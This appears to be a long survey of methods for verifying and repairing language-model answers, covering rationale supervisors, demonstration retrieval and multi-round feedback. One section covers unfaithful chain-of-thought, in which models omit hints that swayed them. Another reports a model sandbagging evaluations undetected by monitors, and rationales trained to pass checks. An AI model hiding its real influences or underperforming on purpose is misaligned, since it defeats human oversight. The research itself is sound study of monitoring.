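A longer rationale gives a model more chances to find fault with a claim. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that label social-media claims real or fake and write a rationale of separate checks, such as whether the source is reliable. Reasoning models ran more checks than instruction-tuned models and called more claims fake. One reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 61.4% accuracy over four benchmarks, while three other large models averaged between 77.7% and 80.6%.

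Wang and colleagues call this over-verification. They argue that a single check pointing to "fake" tends to decide the label, so each additional check is another chance to label a true claim fake. But the comparison is between whole models, so gpt-oss-120b may also have done badly for other reasons.

They also measured how much each step contributed to the predicted label. Writing x for the claim, E for the whole rationale and y for the label, the contribution of a step is

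Δ = log P(y | x, E) − log P(y | x, E without the step)

A negative Δ means that the label becomes more probable when the step is removed. Δ was negative for 42.85% of the steps in rationales with correct labels and 41.55% in those with wrong labels, so counting such steps would hardly help a verifier find wrong answers. The probabilities came from a small Qwen3 model, while larger models wrote the rationales. Δ therefore measures how a step affects a different model's prediction, which is evidence about whether the step supports the label, but not about whether it faithfully reflects the reasoning of the model that wrote it.

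Such contributions are still useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 200,000 rationales, selected partly by the contributions of their steps, and it averaged 83.1% accuracy. The same model averaged 75.8% when trained on all 598,000 rationales with correct labels.

### The argument from unfaithfulness

Some researchers doubt that checking stated reasons can catch biased answers at all. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

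1. Something irrelevant to the question, such as a hint in the prompt or a stereotype from training, can change a model's answer.
2. The model can leave this influence out of its rationale and justify the answer in some other way.
3. A verifier that reads only the rationale cannot detect an influence that the rationale leaves out.
4. Therefore, the verifier can accept an answer that the influence produced.

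The first two premises are empirical, and the early evidence for them dates from 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the examples' correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

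In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short and asked for the answer at that point. On three of eight tasks, two of them sets of grade-school science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks. As Lanham and colleagues note, reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be accurate, so the test can show conditions in which a model could be unfaithful but not prove that it was.

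Newer reasoning models write much longer reasoning, but they still leave out things that influenced their answers. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

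Such rates are only approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. It is also hard to decide when a hint has changed an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found 112 questions on which a DeepSeek model chose the wrong option that a supposed expert had endorsed. The model answered only 48 of these correctly without the endorsement. On one of the 48, it first answered correctly that Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt attributed that option to a "Stanford professor".

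A verifier's chance of detecting what influenced an answer also depends on whether it reads the model's reasoning or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that matched a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it showed the user. The share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

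OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor is substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra's reasoning is shorter. But in some tests, an influence added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". In one of these tests, which involved a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

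The premises therefore hold for current models, but the conclusion is less damaging than it appears. A valid argument from true statements cannot end in a wrong answer, so any rationale for a wrong answer must contain a false statement, an omission or a faulty inference. A verifier with access to the evidence may find that fault without information about its cause. For example, given what Urban II said, it could reject the trade-route answer without being told about the professor.

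### Predicting errors without knowing their causes

Loops like SRVF can also work without faithful rationales, because rationales for wrong labels only need to be recognisably different from rationales for right ones. If a model copies the label Content-Container from a demonstration and then writes that boxes store eggs, its explanation is unfaithful, but the supervisor that Li and colleagues trained can still reject it if it resembles a stored mistake.

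There is indirect evidence that imperfect rationales carry usable information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict its answer to a similar question. For example, a model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The predictor then guesses what the model would answer for a patient who differs in one or two details. If the predictor's accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the score is

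NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

This "normalized simulatability gain" is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 76%, for instance, is a gain of 20%, because it covers 6 of the 30 points available. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading and caused all five predictors to guess wrong.

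These results may not extend far beyond Mayne and colleagues' tasks, which were mostly yes-or-no judgements about rows of tabular data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a similar test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions across five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Both experiments also measure how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour, whereas SRVF has to predict whether a label is correct.

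Even a faithful rationale would not guarantee a good verdict, because the verifier can still misjudge it. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury graded 42% of one model's analyses correctly, whereas always choosing the most common grade would have been correct for 53%. Across analyses from three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect.

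The jury accepted one analysis claiming that a null character (which ends a string in C) inside the text would make the program reserve too little memory. The claim is wrong because the copying functions stop at the same character as the function that measures the length. Two human reviewers rejected the analysis. The jury had all the information needed to find this mistake, so more faithful reasoning would not have helped. Newer models may well do better.

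### Where prediction is not enough

A verifier that learns from past errors, as SRVF's supervisor does, can fail when the errors change. A new source of error might produce wrong labels with rationales that closely resemble the stored good ones. The problem would then be impossible to detect from a single rationale, but a drop in accuracy on labelled sentences would reveal it.

Some questions have no answer key that could reveal such a drop. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A verifier that read only the first explanation would have no reason to object, because the explanation supports the answer. Only the swapped version shows that the stated principle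 did not determine the choice.

This matters most in oversight, where people want to know why a model did something as well as whether the result was right. A model might do poorly on a safety test because it lacks the ability or because it is deliberately underperforming, and an error detector would show only a wrong answer in both cases. OpenAI notes that such cases are hard to distinguish from actions alone and that the model's reasoning could help. But when instructed to underperform on evaluations, GPT-6 Astra could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. An average error rate is also less reassuring here, because the rare cases a monitor misses may be the ones it was meant to find.

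*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that directly shaping a model's reasoning during training may make the reasoning reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. A model rewarded when its rationales pass a check could learn to write acceptable rationales without changing how it chooses answers. The same could happen with SRVF if anyone used its supervisor's scores as a reward.

Li, Ma and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which links they have tested between a model's computation, its written reasoning, its output and the monitor's verdict. They do this for their own experiment with expert endorsements. In all 22 cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. They conclude that a university could use such a monitor to flag answers changed by an endorsement in similar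 cases, but should not show students the model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer.

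## Choosing new demonstrations as feedback

When the rationale supervisor rejects an answer, SRVF replaces the demonstrations. Li and colleagues argue that keeping the old ones would lead the model back to its first answer, and that removing them would make the retry a zero-shot task, which is harder than the few-shot task the model just got wrong.

Li and colleagues' adaptation of Self-Refine shows the difficulty. They put a warning about the mistake at the top of the prompt and repeated the whole first prompt, including the old demonstrations, because omitting that prompt would have worsened the results. The old demonstrations' influence is limited, though, since SRVF retries that kept them still raised the average score, although by less than retries with new ones.

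### From a rejected rationale to a new prompt

Suppose the model has answered y with rationale r, and the supervisor has rejected r. The supervisor looks through B, the stored biased rationales that support the same label y, and finds the k most similar to r, using the same measure of similarity as for its verdict. Each of these came from a labelled training sentence. The system takes those sentences, with their correct labels and unbiased rationales, as the new demonstrations:

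D′ = { (xᵢ, uᵢ, yᵢ) : bᵢ is among the k members of B most similar to r }

Here bᵢ is a faulty rationale that the model generated for training sentence xᵢ, uᵢ is the unbiased rationale for that sentence, and yᵢ is its correct label. The next attempt is f(D′, x).

The faulty rationales serve only as search keys. The new prompt leaves them out, along with the model's first answer and the fact that the supervisor rejected it, so the retry uses an ordinary extraction prompt with different examples.

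The model labelled "please move the eggs into the box" as Content-Container, and the supervisor rejected its rationale. The table lists three invented mistakes that the supervisor might have stored, each with a rationale that wrongly supports Content-Container.

| Training sentence | Similarity of its faulty rationale to the rejected one | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Someone putting apples into a basket | 0.82 | Entity-Destination |
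| Someone buying a bunch of flowers | 0.55 | Member-Collection |
| The pages of a book | 0.41 | Component-Whole |

With k = 2, the new prompt contains the apples and flowers demonstrations. According to the explanation for the apples sentence, someone is putting the apples somewhere, which makes the basket their destination. If the model follows this pattern, it will identify "move" as the movement in the eggs sentence and answer Entity-Destination.

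Li and colleagues found that, across 12 SemEval settings with Llama-2-7b-chat, the number of Entity-Destination sentences mislabelled as Content-Container fell from 687 before correction to 437 after it, or by 36%. Some of those 250 sentences may have moved to another wrong label, so the drop may overstate the number of corrected answers. It also reflects the whole loop, including the verdicts, and not just the choice of examples.

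### The rejected label disappears from the examples

Under these definitions, no demonstration in the new prompt can have the label that the supervisor has just rejected, which Li and colleagues do not discuss. A rationale enters the biased set only if it supports a label other than its sentence's correct one. When the supervisor rejects Content-Container, it searches only the biased rationales that support Content-Container, so each of their sentences has a different correct label.

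Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, start from an earlier finding that the labels on demonstrations bias a model's predictions. Removing every example of a label judged wrong should therefore make the model less likely to predict that label. If the verdict was right, this steers the model away from repeating its mistake.

The same rule works against the model when the supervisor rejects a correct answer. Suppose the model correctly labels "there are 5 eggs in the box" as Content-Container and the supervisor rejects the answer. The new prompt may include examples about apples being put into a basket, a bunch of flowers and the pages of a book, but it cannot include any examples of Content-Container. The model can still choose that label from the list of ten, but every example supports a different one.

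A second rejection may undo the damage. If the model switches to Entity-Destination and the supervisor rejects that too, the next search covers mistakes that support Entity-Destination, and some of those sentences may really be Content-Container. But the loop doesn't record which labels it has rejected, so a wrong label can come back in the same way. If the model repeats its first answer with nearly the same rationale, the search will return nearly the same examples.

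An experiment on photographs suggests how much accuracy can fall when demonstrations omit the right label. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, identify birds from 200 species. Without demonstrations, the model had misidentified every labelled photo of 77 species. Photos of these species made up 39% of the test set. When Zhao and Yu drew demonstrations only from photos the model had identified correctly, no example could show the right species, and accuracy on these test photos was 11.66%. It was 80.00% when they drew demonstrations only from misidentified photos, shown with their correct names. These species were the hardest for the model, whereas a false alarm occurs when the model has already found the right label once, so omitting the right label probably reduces accuracy much less in SRVF.

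Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues choose examples that keep the first answer available. They start with sentences similar to the test sentence and consider which labels the model has trouble telling apart. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the method, describes the filters. The model must have misclassified the example, and both the correct label and the model's wrong answer must be among the labels it has trouble telling apart for the test sentence. For the eggs sentence, the prompt could then include both Entity-Destination sentences mistaken for Content-Container and Content-Container sentences mistaken for Entity-Destination. Across three text classification tasks, examples that passed all the filters brought the largest gains.

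Adding one sound example of the rejected label to each retry could give SRVF a similar safeguard. The model could then return more easily to a label that the supervisor wrongly rejected, but it would also be more likely to repeat a label that the supervisor was right to reject.

### What to match on

SRVF uses rationales to search for demonstrations only after a rejection. For the first attempt, Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing them. Even without correction, the choice changed Llama-2-7b-chat's average micro-F1 by nearly 17 points. The score was 31.6 with random demonstrations, 43.4 with demonstrations of similar meaning, and 48.4 with demonstrations chosen by an encoder trained on the task.

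To find sentences with similar meaning, they used an encoder from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). The version in SRVF learned from annotated pairs of sentences to give similar vectors to a sentence and one that follows from it, and dissimilar vectors to sentences that contradict each other. The vector represents the whole sentence, regardless of which two entities are marked in it. For the instruction to move eggs, the encoder might well choose "there are 5 eggs in the box", which is about the same things but has a different label.

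The task-trained encoder follows *GPT-RE* (2023), an earlier system for relation extraction. Li and colleagues trained BERT to classify the relations in the labelled sentences, with symbols marking the two entities, and compared sentences by the vectors of those entities and of a marker at the start. *GPT-RE* added reasoning to its demonstrations, which GPT-3 wrote when asked for the clues that lead to the correct relation, much as in label-guided intervention. Retrieving these demonstrations with a task-trained encoder instead of SimCSE raised GPT-3's score from 79.88 to 91.82 on SemEval and from 33.18 to 70.97 on TACRED. An encoder trained this way has already learned to do most of the task, so some of the gain may come from the labels of the examples it picks, which amount to a hint about the answer.

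Choosing demonstrations by similarity in meaning can also mislead the model. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what would be hardest to dust. The most similar training questions, used as demonstrations, were also about dust, and the answer to the last one was "most buildings". That was also an option in the test question, and GPT-3.5 wrongly chose it. With four random demonstrations, it answered correctly.

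The proposed method chooses demonstrations by their similarity to the model's reasoning. The model first reasons about the question without demonstrations. An encoder then finds the four training examples most similar to that reasoning, and the model answers again with those examples in the prompt. The next search uses the new reasoning. After three rounds, the system takes the most common answer. Accuracy averaged 69.8% over six datasets, compared with 68.1% for a method that chose examples by similarity to the question and used the same number of votes.

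This resembles SRVF's loop without the verifier, and the difference matters when the reasoning is wrong. A rationale that describes the box as holding the eggs would probably lead to training sentences about things in containers, which would confirm the error. SRVF compares the same rationale with earlier mistakes and shows the model the correct labels for those mistakes.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, ignore the test question and look for examples that the model gets confidently wrong. They measure this with a ratio:

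ψ = (highest probability the model gives to any wrong label) / (probability it gives to the correct label)

If the model gave Content-Container a probability of 0.6 and Entity-Destination 0.2 for the sentence about putting apples into a basket, ψ would be 3. Any value above 1 means the model gives a wrong label a higher probability than the correct one. In-Context Reflection starts with 16 random demonstrations, scores a pool of candidates, and replaces eight of the 16 with the candidates that have the highest ψ. It then uses the same prompt for every question in the task. Across five sets of classification tasks, its accuracy averaged 80.0%, four points above the best competing method.

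That rival was a simple version of the method of Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues. It only requires an example's correct label to be one of the model's two most likely answers. It averaged 76.0% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for retrieval by meaning, although Xu and Zhang write that it did worse. They also found that the test questions whose answers changed under their own prompts were no closer in meaning to the demonstrations than other questions were. An example can therefore influence answers to questions it does not resemble, although they tested one fixed prompt per task, not examples chosen for each question.

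Grammar correction is a good task for comparing demonstrations chosen for similar meaning with those chosen for similar mistakes, because two sentences on the same subject seldom contain the same error. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, had a language model explain the errors in a collection of corrected sentences. For a new sentence, the model writes a provisional explanation of what might be wrong, and the system retrieves examples with similar explanations. They scored the results with F0.5, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to precision, the share of the system's corrections that are right. Across five languages, matching on explanations beat matching on meaning by only about 0.3 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini.

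Li, Luo and colleagues also had Llama write an explanation as a reasoning step before each correction. On English, F0.5 fell from 54.60 to 41.27. They suggest that the explanations may be too poor to reason from, or that the extra step may distract the model from its instructions. Such explanations were still slightly useful as search keys, even though reasoning from them made the corrections worse. SRVF relies on a similar effect when it searches with a rationale it has just rejected.

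In *Encode Errors*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) identify errors from the model's hidden states instead of from an explanation. They compare the states at the words the model changes with those at the words it leaves alone, and extract the main directions in which the two differ. To test what these directions capture, they wrote sentences about sport with one kind of tense error and sentences about art with another. An ordinary sentence encoder grouped new examples by subject, while their method grouped them by type of error.

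Llama 3.1 8B scored an F0.5 of 58.96 on an English test set, compared with 54.60 when examples were matched on explanations. Most of the improvement came from leaving correct text alone. In Romanian, unnecessary or wrong corrections fell from 1,694 to 1,153, while right ones rose only from 1,067 to 1,081. When the model makes a needless change, the search can find similar needless changes in the database, so the prompt can include examples that support the original wording. SRVF's retries can't do this, because their examples always contradict the first answer. Peng and colleagues also varied the number of examples with the number of errors and improved the prompt for the first attempt, so better matching may not account for the whole difference.

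Zhao and Yu's method, SMILE, matches demonstrations to the model's answer. Before testing, they run the model on labelled images and store its mistakes, each with the right and the wrong answer. For a new image, the model makes a first guess, and the system retrieves stored mistakes whose wrong answers are similar in meaning to that guess. The prompt shows these mistakes with their correct answers and describes them as tricky examples "previously confused with the predicted answer". SMILE has no verifier and uses stored mistakes for every question, even when the first guess is correct. The prompt therefore also includes the labelled images that look most like the new one, so that an example with the right answer can still appear.

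The next table applies each kind of matching to the eggs sentence after a first answer of Content-Container. The retrieved examples are invented.

| Matching on | Likely example | Its correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | "There are 5 eggs in the box" | Content-Container |
| Task-trained encoder | Someone pouring milk into a jug | Entity-Destination |
| The model's reasoning | Apples already in a basket | Content-Container |
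| Misconfidence | The sentences the model misjudges most confidently, whatever the question | Any |
| Predicted answer | Any sentence mistaken for Content-Container, such as the pages of a book | Any except Content-Container |
| Rejected rationale | Someone putting apples into a basket | Any except Content-Container |

When labels come from a fixed list, the predicted answer is too coarse to rank demonstrations that share the same mistaken label. For example, every sentence mislabeled as Content-Container matches that answer equally well. SRVF can rank these sentences by rationale, provided that the encoder has learned to tell one mistake from another.

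### Do models repeat their mistakes?

Retrieving old mistakes only helps if new ones resemble them. Zhao and Yu tested this by recording each error as a pair of right and wrong answers, such as a song sparrow identified as a fox sparrow. On new bird photos, 94.2% of the model's mistakes repeated a pair that had already occurred in the labelled photos, compared with only 3.0% on open-ended questions about images.

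The bird figure partly reflects how many errors the model made. It misidentified 4,881 of the 5,994 labelled photos, so it had many pairs to repeat. But the errors also have a pattern, since the 100 most common pairs accounted for 42.1% of the mistakes on labelled photos, compared with 10.6% when Zhao and Yu shuffled the wrong answers at random.

Wrong answers to open-ended questions rarely repeat word for word because a model can express the same mistake in many ways. But they tend to be close in meaning to the right answers, such as "circle" for "round". On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between wrong answers and right ones was 0.662, compared with 0.518 for randomly paired answers. SMILE therefore compares answers by meaning. When Zhao and Yu required an exact match instead, the score on the open-ended questions fell from 47.80% to 40.46%.

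Relation extraction has a fixed list of labels, like the bird task, and the 687 eggs-and-box confusions suggest that its errors repeat too. But TACRED's labels allow more than 1,600 kinds of confusion, and the 5-shot setting has only 210 labelled sentences to collect examples from. For many mistakes, the supervisor may have no stored case of the same confusion, so it would have to retrieve the nearest case of a different confusion.

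SMILE scored an average of 3.09 points higher across four benchmarks and four models than CIRCLES, the best competing method, which searches for images that differ from the test image in a single attribute. The gain was smallest where errors repeated most exactly.

| Benchmark | Task | Average gain over CIRCLES |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | Naming bird species | 0.6 |
| Flowers | Naming flowers | 1.3 |
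| OK-VQA | Open questions that need outside knowledge | 3.6 |
| VizWiz | Open questions from blind photographers | 6.9 |

On birds, similar-looking photos already give the model most of the help it needs. VizWiz contributes more than half of the overall gain, and without it the average gain is 1.8 points. SMILE has another advantage on VizWiz, where about a third of the questions have no answer in the image. The system replaces the model's answer with "unanswerable" when at least half of the examples in the prompt have that label. Zhao and Yu took the scores for CIRCLES from the CIRCLES paper.

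A comparison within SMILE better isolates the effect of matching. With one model, similar images alone gave 81.18% on birds and 43.16% on OK-VQA. Adding randomly chosen mistakes changed these to 81.23% and 42.86%, while adding mistakes matched to the first guess gave 82.55% and 47.80%. Random mistakes had almost no effect, and matched mistakes helped mainly on open-ended questions.

For species with at least four correctly identified and four misidentified labelled photos, demonstrations from the correctly identified ones gave higher accuracy (92.42%) than those from the misidentified ones (83.27%). The misidentified photos were valuable because they were often the only ones that showed the right species, not because mistakes make better demonstrations. SMILE also depends on an informative first guess. If the guess is unrelated to the right answer, the stored mistakes that match it will not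 help. Similarly, SRVF's stored mistakes will not help correct a rationale whose error is unlike any of them.

### How many examples, and of which kind

Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in SRVF's retries on SemEval. In most cases the score rose as the number went from one to three, and it fell when the number exceeded seven. They used five for SemEval, half as many as in the first prompt, and four for the other two benchmarks, where they did not test other numbers.

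They suggest that too few examples leave out useful information and too many add noise. This is likely because the supervisor ranks mistakes by similarity, so each further example comes from a less similar mistake. In the eggs case, the example about apples shows the model what it overlooked, but the one about the pages of a book doesn't involve movement. The number of examples can also overstate their variety, because a single training sentence may have produced several faulty rationales for the same label, all of which lead back to one demonstration.

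The mix of examples matters as well as the number. When Xu and Zhang filled the whole prompt, rather than half of it, with confidently misjudged examples, accuracy fell by 5.1 to 12.0 points on four sets of tasks, but by only 0.6 on the fifth, GLUE, whose labels are evenly balanced. They conclude that the random half of the prompt preserves information about how common each label is. SRVF replaces the whole prompt on a retry and leaves out one label, so it may lose some of that information too.

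Li, Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in grammar correction. They used eight demonstrations and varied how many were error-free. As that number rose, the model's corrections generally became more precise, but it missed more errors. F0.5 was highest with four or five error-free examples. A prompt in which every sentence needs correcting seems to encourage needless corrections. Similarly, a model could change labels needlessly if every example in a retry prompt contradicts its first answer. Li and colleagues did not test a mixed prompt for SRVF.

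## Whether models act on feedback, and what repeated rounds add

Feedback repairs an answer only if the model revises the answer correctly. For example, a model may be told that "move" makes the box a destination in "please move the eggs into the box" and still answer Content-Container. Acting on feedback is therefore a separate ability from detecting errors. To measure it, researchers need feedback they know is correct, because otherwise a revision could fail due to either wrong feedback or the model's inability to use it.

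### From a bare verdict to a repair

Written feedback can show that the model's answer is wrong, where the error is, what it is, or how to fix it. SRVF's new demonstrations provide none of this information, because the retry prompt does not mention the first answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared three of these levels with no feedback. They had one model plant an error in each of a strong model's answers to difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic. It might drop the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. A third model, the reviser, then had one chance to improve each answer.

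The table shows what each level might look like for the problem about three boxes of 12 eggs, in which four eggs break. The wrong solution is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 12 = 24. The percentages are the shares of planted errors that two revisers fixed.

| Feedback | Example | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | "There is a mistake" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
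| Where the error is | "The second step is wrong" | Not tested | Not tested |
| What the error is | "You took four eggs from every box, but only four broke in total" | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to repair it | "Subtract 4 from 36 instead of 12" | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained fewer points than Qwen3-8B because it fixed most errors without help. The gains were similar relative to the errors each model had left to fix. Repair instructions cut the number of unfixed errors by 68% for Gemini and 62% for Qwen, while a verdict alone cut it by 25% and 20%. Even with instructions, Qwen left about one error in five unfixed.

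A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision fixed the error, and it agreed well with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). But planted errors may be easier to fix than a model's own, because the cause of its own mistake is still there on the second attempt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used complaints from real conversations. On these, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%, although the judge's agreement with annotators was only 0.24.

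### Ten rounds with the answer key

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave near-ideal feedback to five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a worked solution if the benchmark had one, then explained the error. A filter hid the final answer in the feedback. In one example, someone with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The model correctly finds that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts the 2 from 58. The feedback was to subtract the 2 from 35 instead.

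The model then tried again for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, exam questions and multiplication. The loop stopped at the first right answer, so accuracy could not fall.

Accuracy rose fastest in the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15–25% short of that score, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they ended 3–8% short. Models did worst on an unfamiliar kind of multiplication that follows base-16 rules. None scored above 20% on it, although both versions of Claude were nearly perfect on ordinary five-digit multiplication.

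The clearest evidence that models resist feedback comes from a condition in which they learned only that their answer was wrong. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong at the end, compared with 3.5% with detailed feedback. On other multiple-choice tests, models also kept returning to the same one or two options. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this, because avoiding an option that the prompt already marks as wrong takes no knowledge of the subject.

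Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then had o4-mini classify, by cause, the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved on four of the tasks. In 62.8% to 100% of these problems, Claude had failed to use clear and accurate feedback. Faulty feedback accounted for 25% to 31% on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answer to use when writing feedback. It accounted for 0% to 14% on AIME and GPQA, which come with worked solutions.

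Several plausible causes did not explain this resistance. Problems that needed more reasoning steps were hardly more resistant to correction. The familiarity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent effect. Different models failed to correct their answers on different questions, so a shared set of hard questions was not the cause. Presenting the history as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference. When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time.

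Confidence did predict resistance. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped those with the same final answer, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i. H is zero if all 50 answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. When H was near zero, feedback removed almost none of the remaining errors, while at higher values it removed 40% to 80%. But the model had already read the feedback when it produced these samples. If all 50 repeat the old wrong answer, the feedback has already failed, so H may partly measure resistance instead of explaining it.

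Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Making the sampling more random with each round gave more varied answers but hardly improved accuracy. Drawing 25 answers per round and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, though it still fell short of the ceiling. SRVF could do the same by ruling out rejected labels, but its verdicts don't come from an answer key, so a single mistaken rejection would permanently exclude the right label.

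### Exact feedback on length and wording

Newer results are much more favourable to the strongest models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, using tasks that a program can check completely. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation and judged success by the same rules. Each model attempted three kinds of task, 480 of each, with up to eight revisions per task.

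Exact-length tasks require a text that has a set number of words and includes certain words or phrases. The report gives the current word count, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. Lexical tasks require particular words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence.

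Averaged over the three kinds, final success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The next table shows the share of exact-length tasks that six of the models had completed at each point.

| Model | First draft | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 4 revisions | 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
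| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 19.8% | 42.2% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Extra attempts alone can't explain the top scores. Nine independent drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol, at a 5.2% success rate, would have produced at least one success on no more than 38% of the tasks. Size and age predict the ranking poorly, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, finished ahead of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7 Plus.

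A model that writes better first drafts has less to repair, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave pairs of models the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. When both revised Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6% of tasks and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%. Llama led by 42 to 77 percentage points in all six comparisons, so most of its advantage came from how it revised. The test used only four small models and does not explain the differences among the leading ones.

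Another test examined single edits by keeping the text the same and varying how many words the model had to add or delete. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request from deleting ten words to adding 20. Gemma 2 9B's median edits were close to the requested size, yet over eight revisions it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, in which an edit that is one word off still fails.

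In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, the model produced a complete text identical to one the program had already rejected. Between 49% and 71% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row. Among exact-length runs still unfinished after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after adjusting for how far the current draft was from the target. This is an association, and whatever keeps the model from succeeding may also cause the repetition.

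The researchers also tested whether the history in the prompt keeps a model stuck. In exact-length runs that had begun to repeat, they deleted all but the latest draft and report. The share of runs that produced a new text on the next attempt rose by 42 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose far less, by 11 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5 points to 8.3% for GLM-4. With some other models and tasks, the deletion made repetition more likely. SRVF leaves the history out of every retry, but these results suggest that leaving it out will not repair many answers by itself.

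Jiang, Liu and colleagues showed that the best current models can follow exact feedback over several rounds, but they tested text constraints rather than reasoning problems. A model told that its text is seven words too long only has to delete seven words, and many choices will work. A model given an accurate critique of its mathematical solution may still need to find an argument that is beyond its ability. The tests in *Feedback Friction* were closer to reasoning but used much older models, so the two studies cannot show how much of the difference in their results is due to progress in models.

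### Finding the step where the error began

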